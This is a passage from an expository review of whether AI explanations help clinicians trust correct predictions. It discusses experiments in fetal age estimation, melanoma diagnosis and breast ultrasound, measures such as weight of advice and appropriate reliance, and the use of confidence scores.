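Other studies of combined models involve clinicians but don't test whether the model helps them. *A systematic review of multimodal machine learning models for heart failure classification* (2026) describes a study that compared a model with five chest radiologists. The model was right 69.6% of the time, and the radiologists' joint answer was right 59.3% of the time. The radiologists worked without the model, so the study doesn't show how accurate they would be with it.

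To test Mrs Berg's model properly, researchers would give neurologists the scan and the clinical data, then randomly assign them to see either the 80% alone or the 80% with each input's contribution. Some cases should contain a known error in one input, such as another patient's p-tau217 result or an old scan labelled as new. The researchers could then check whether neurologists who saw the contributions found the faulty input more often, and whether finding it improved their decision about the PET scan. They would also need cases in which both inputs are correct, because doctors would also find the planted errors if the explanation simply made them suspicious of everything.

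## Do explanations lead clinicians to trust the right predictions?

There is little evidence that explanations lead clinicians to trust the right predictions. Explanations raise clinicians' trust in some experiments and leave it unchanged in others, but most researchers don't check whether the extra trust goes to correct predictions. In the main experiments on this question, both the model and the clinicians had images but no clinical data.

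### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, in which clinicians rate either their agreement with statements such as "I trust the algorithm" or how much they trust each prediction. They measure reliance by observing what clinicians do. In the simulation study *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, for example, physicians changed their prescription in 46% of 228 trials after seeing an AI's recommendation.

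When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far a clinician moves towards the model. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, did this for estimates of a fetus's age, using a measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Suppose a clinician first estimates 200 days, sees that the model estimates 220, and settles on 213. The weight is (200 − 213) / (200 − 220) = 0.65, so the clinician moved 65% of the way to the model's estimate. A weight of 0 means the clinician kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the model's. A negative weight means they moved away from the model's estimate. The formula also works for probabilities. If Mrs Berg's doctor first guesses 30%, sees the model's 80% and settles on 60%, the weight is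 0.6.

A high weight is only good if the model deserves it. Nicolson and colleagues therefore check whether the model's estimate or the clinician's first estimate was closer to the truth, and sort each case into one of three groups:

- **Appropriate reliance:** the clinician moved towards the model's estimate when it was more accurate than their own, or didn't when it wasn't.
- **Over-reliance:** the clinician moved towards the model's estimate when it was no more accurate than their own.
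- **Under-reliance:** the clinician didn't move towards the model's estimate although it was more accurate.

In the example, moving from 200 to 213 days is appropriate reliance if the true age is 215 days, but over-reliance if it is 198 days. The definition can even count a move that improves the estimate as over-reliance. If the true age is 209 days, the clinician's first estimate is wrong by 9 days and the model's by 11, but the final estimate is wrong by only 4.

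A clinician can also score well on this measure by always following a good model. If the model's estimate is closer to the truth than the clinician's for 80% of images, a clinician who always moves towards it scores 80% for appropriate reliance, even if they cannot tell its good estimates from its bad ones.

### Estimating the age of a fetus

Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician took part in Nicolson's experiment. They estimated the age of the fetus in each of 65 ultrasound images of the head, first alone, then with the model's estimate (a range of about two weeks), and finally with an explanation as well. At least a day passed between stages.

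The model was a version of the prototype network ProtoPNet. Its explanations showed the closest matches from the training images, with heatmaps. The team simplified the model so that four prototypes covered 80% of its reasoning on average, up from 42%.

| Measure | Alone | With predictions | With explanations too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
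| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The predictions reduced the average error by almost eight days. The explanations reduced it by another 1.4 days, which could easily be due to chance. Of the measures in the table, only confidence changed significantly when the team added explanations, and it rose by just 0.06 points. The clinicians may have felt surer only because they were doing the task for the third time.

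Explanations affected individual clinicians very differently. With explanations, errors fell by up to 7.1 days for six clinicians and rose by up to 4.6 days for four. One clinician said that seeing which area the model had used improved their trust and understanding. Their estimates were within the model's range 49% of the time before the explanations and 98% afterwards, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". This clinician's agreement with the model fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days.

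Both changes make sense because the model alone was much more accurate than the clinicians, with an average error of 9.4 days, so anyone who followed it more was likely to improve. The explanations seem to have changed how much these two clinicians followed the model, but may not have helped either of them recognise its mistakes.

With only ten participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so the effect of the explanations can't be separated from practice or fatigue. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare it with a growth chart, and nobody had trained these participants to judge age by eye. They might rely less on a model in work they know well.

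### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

Explanations that use clinicians' own vocabulary have produced better results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a model that looks for named features, such as grey patterns or white lines, in magnified photographs of skin lesions. The model diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. Its explanation names the features and outlines where it found them.

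In the experiment, 116 clinicians, almost all of them dermatologists, each classified 15 images as melanomas or harmless moles. They worked alone, then with the model's diagnosis, then with its explanation too, with at least two weeks between stages. Their average accuracy was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation added, and the last increase could be due to chance. The team reports that explanations raised trust by 17.5% and clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%.

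Those percentages make the changes sound larger than they were. Judging by the average scores in the paper, trust rose from about 6.7 to 6.95 on a ten-point scale (less than 4%), and confidence from about 7.5 to 7.8. The reported figures are probably averages of the percentage change for each image, which exaggerate increases. For example, if a clinician's trust rises from 2 to 4 on one image and falls from 4 to 2 on another, the average change is +25%, although total trust is the same.

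There is no sign that the extra trust went to the right predictions. With explanations, clinicians' agreement with the model rose from 77.1% to 79.5% overall, and from 63.0% to 67.9% when the model was wrong. The increase when the model was wrong could be due to chance, but the explanations clearly didn't make clinicians much better at rejecting errors. This fits the experiments in which heatmaps did little to protect hospital clinicians from a biased model, and written reasons led people without medical training to follow wrong advice more often.

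The trust scores may also reflect agreement with the model more than trust in it. Clinicians rated their trust at an average of 7.55 out of 10 when they agreed with the model's diagnosis and 4.8 when they disagreed. When the clinician and the model both diagnosed melanoma, trust was somewhat higher if the model identified the same features that the clinician had chosen when working alone.

A second experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find a gain in accuracy. It tested an improved model with 76 dermatologists, who each diagnosed 16 images. Accuracy was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013). The gain amounts to about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20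 and stayed the same for 22.

The team suggests that the new explanations worked better because they showed only the feature the model was most confident about, whereas the earlier ones could also include weak evidence. That is plausible, but the explanations always came second and on the same images, so the dermatologists could also have improved with practice. The team cites research showing that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen, but practice could have helped even if the dermatologists didn't recognise any of the images.

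The 2025 experiment tracked where dermatologists looked but did not measure trust. Even without explanations, dermatologists looked harder when they disagreed with the model, with their eyes stopping on an average of 19.6 points, compared with 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7.

The explanations may have helped dermatologists reject wrong predictions, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, while agreement with the model rose by only 1.9 points. If dermatologists had only accepted more of the model's suggestions, accuracy could not have risen by more than agreement did. However, the agreement figure comes from the 753 assessments used for the eye-tracking analysis and the accuracy figure comes from a larger set, so the difference may mean nothing.

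### When clinicians get more explanation

In another experiment, adding more explanation lowered accuracy. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) tested 28 clinicians involved in breast cancer care, 17 of them radiologists. The clinicians classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, in rounds of ten. They had no help in the first round and saw the model's diagnosis in the second, and each later round added more information. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports stress and mental demand for what appear to be the same clinicians.

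The table gives the statistical estimates from both papers. Trust, mental demand and stress are on five-point scales.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Trust | Mental demand | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 73.6% | 3.03 | 1.71 | 1.07 |
| Plus probabilities | 74.1% | 2.98 | 1.68 | 1.29 |
| Plus tumour location | 66.3% | 3.09 | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| Plus high- and low-confidence areas | 66.8% | 2.89 | 1.61 | 1.29 |

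Trust and mental demand didn't change significantly, but accuracy fell by about seven points once the display included the tumour's location. Stress also rose significantly when the location first appeared. With the fullest display, clinicians took about 55% longer per image than with the diagnosis alone, and found the suggestions harder to understand.

Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that the simplest of the four displays was the best. Their results are compatible with that, but every clinician saw the displays in the same order. Clinicians had assessed 30 images by the time the tumour's location appeared, and may have been tired. The drop of seven points also amounts to less than one image per clinician in a round of ten. If the rounds used different images, a slightly harder set could explain the drop.

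The kind of explanation may matter more than the amount. An outline shows where a tumour is, but a radiologist can often see that already and still has to decide whether it is benign or malignant. The features named in Chanda's experiments help with the diagnosis itself, which is to distinguish melanomas from moles.

### Counting the studies

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) reviewed ten studies published by March 2023. Five found that explanations increased trust. Two found that the effect depended on factors such as the form of the explanation, and the other three found no effect or reached no clear conclusion.

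The evidence is weaker than five out of ten suggests. One of the five was a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan. Those who considered AI results more explainable were also more inclined to trust them, but that doesn't show that an explanation would raise a particular doctor's trust. Another of the five did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. Rosenbacke rated the risk of bias as at least moderate in all ten studies.

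None of the ten studies tried to establish how much trust was appropriate. A study of 41 physicians and pharmacists who used software for chemotherapy prescriptions came close. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

A larger review found the same gap two years later. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, examined 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, with or without explanations. Only 57 measured trust. Of these, 41 used questionnaires or similar ratings, 17 observed behaviour, and just six used a measure of whether trust matched the AI's performance. (Some used several methods.)

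Trust, confidence or willingness to use the AI increased in 28 of the 57 studies. Ten reported misplaced trust, such as accepting wrong advice or dismissing useful alerts, and five found neutral or mixed effects. Strong and colleagues also list 11 studies in which trust matched the AI's competence, although three of these also found some over-reliance. In one of the more encouraging experiments, which varied whether the recommendations were correct, clinicians who saw explanations were better overall than those who didn't at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

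We can't estimate from these counts how often explanations lead to better-placed trust, because the studies differ so much and many did not test explanations separately. The counts do show that researchers rarely examine whether explanations have this effect. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, distinguishes perceived trust from justified trust and warns that persuasive but vague heatmaps can hide a model's failures. Such a heatmap would appear successful in a study whose questionnaire measured only perceived trust.

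### Do clinicians know which explanations help them?

Developers often ask clinicians whether an explanation was useful, but the answers may not predict how much the explanation affects clinicians' decisions. Nicolson and colleagues report that *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) found no correlation between how useful doctors said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions.

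Physicians' ratings of explanations may not reflect how much they look at them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* compared physicians' ratings of four kinds of explanation with how often their eyes stopped on each, and found no correlation for any of the four. The physicians paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, but not clearly more to the explanations that came with the unsafe ones. This suggests they noticed something was wrong but didn't use the explanations to investigate.

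In Nicolson's experiment, by contrast, clinicians who agreed more strongly that the explanations had helped them tended to have larger drops in error when explanations were added (a correlation of −0.74 between agreement and the change in error). Nothing the team asked about beforehand, including age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit.

The two sets of results may be compatible. Clinicians who like an explanation may follow the model more, which improves their estimates if the model is much better than they are, as it was in Nicolson's experiment. With a worse model, the same clinicians could find the explanations just as helpful and make larger errors. The correlation comes from only ten people and was one of many the team tested, so it needs replicating.

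Eye tracking can show whether clinicians look back at the evidence, which a questionnaire can't. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* argues this for chest X-rays. But a clinician can look at the right part of an X-ray and still misread it, so researchers also need to record the clinician's decision and whether it was right.

### Confidence scores and error rates

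Clinicians could also use a model's error rate, or a confidence score for each prediction, to decide when to trust the model. One participant in Nicolson's study wanted only proof that the algorithm was accurate.

An error rate helps a doctor decide whether to use a model at all, but it doesn't show which predictions are wrong, and a confidence score might. Suppose a model is right for 81 of 100 patients and a doctor working alone is right for 75. A doctor who knew only this would do best to follow the model every time. Now suppose the model is confident about 60 of the patients and right for 57 of them, but right for only 24 of the other 40. If the doctor is equally accurate in both groups, the doctor would be right for 30 of those 40. Following the model for the 60 and ignoring it for the 40 would then give 57 + 30 = 87 correct answers. The doctor would rely on the model appropriately without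 any explanation of how it works.

Confidence scores can help clinicians decide when to trust a model only if the scores are reliable. Neural networks are often overconfident, so Chanda and colleagues adjusted their model's scores to match how often it was right. In their 2024 experiment, the explanations described the evidence for each feature as "strong" or weaker. Clinicians trusted the model about equally whether it was certain (average trust 6.95) or not (6.96). They also agreed with most of its wrong predictions, despite knowing its sensitivity and specificity. The experiment doesn't show what effect those figures had, because clinicians had them both with and without explanations.

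Low confidence scores had more effect in Rezaeian's experiment, where the display gave a percentage for each diagnosis. When the model's highest probability was below 90%, clinicians trusted and agreed with it slightly less than when they saw no score, and took longer to decide. This is an appropriate response to an uncertain prediction, but a model's highest probability tends to be lower for ambiguous images, so clinicians might have hesitated over these even without a score.

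Rezaeian and colleagues' results don't support their further claim that high scores substantially increased trust and led to over-reliance. Trust rose by only 0.10 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.169). They base the claim of over-reliance on a 1.5-point fall in accuracy, which they report as significant (p = 0.020), yet they report an 8.7-point fall for low scores as not significant (p = 0.675). The two p-values look swapped, since the high- and low-score groups have similar margins of error for the other outcomes. If they are, the significant fall was for low scores, perhaps because those images were harder.

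Studies outside medicine give some support to both alternatives. Rezaeian and colleagues cite an experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which telling people how past predictions had turned out affected their trust and performance more than explanations did. They also cite work by Zhang and colleagues suggesting that confidence scores help people adjust their trust. A clinic could tell its doctors how past predictions had turned out, but for a model like Mrs Berg's it would have to wait for PET results and would have none for patients who never had the scan.

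Her doctor would also need an error rate measured in patients like her. Liang's amyloid model did much worse outside Florida, so doctors elsewhere would trust it too much if they relied on its Florida results. A confidence score would not reveal that someone had entered another patient's p-tau217 result, because the score could be just as high with the wrong number. Her doctor could catch the mistake only by seeing which blood result the model had used.
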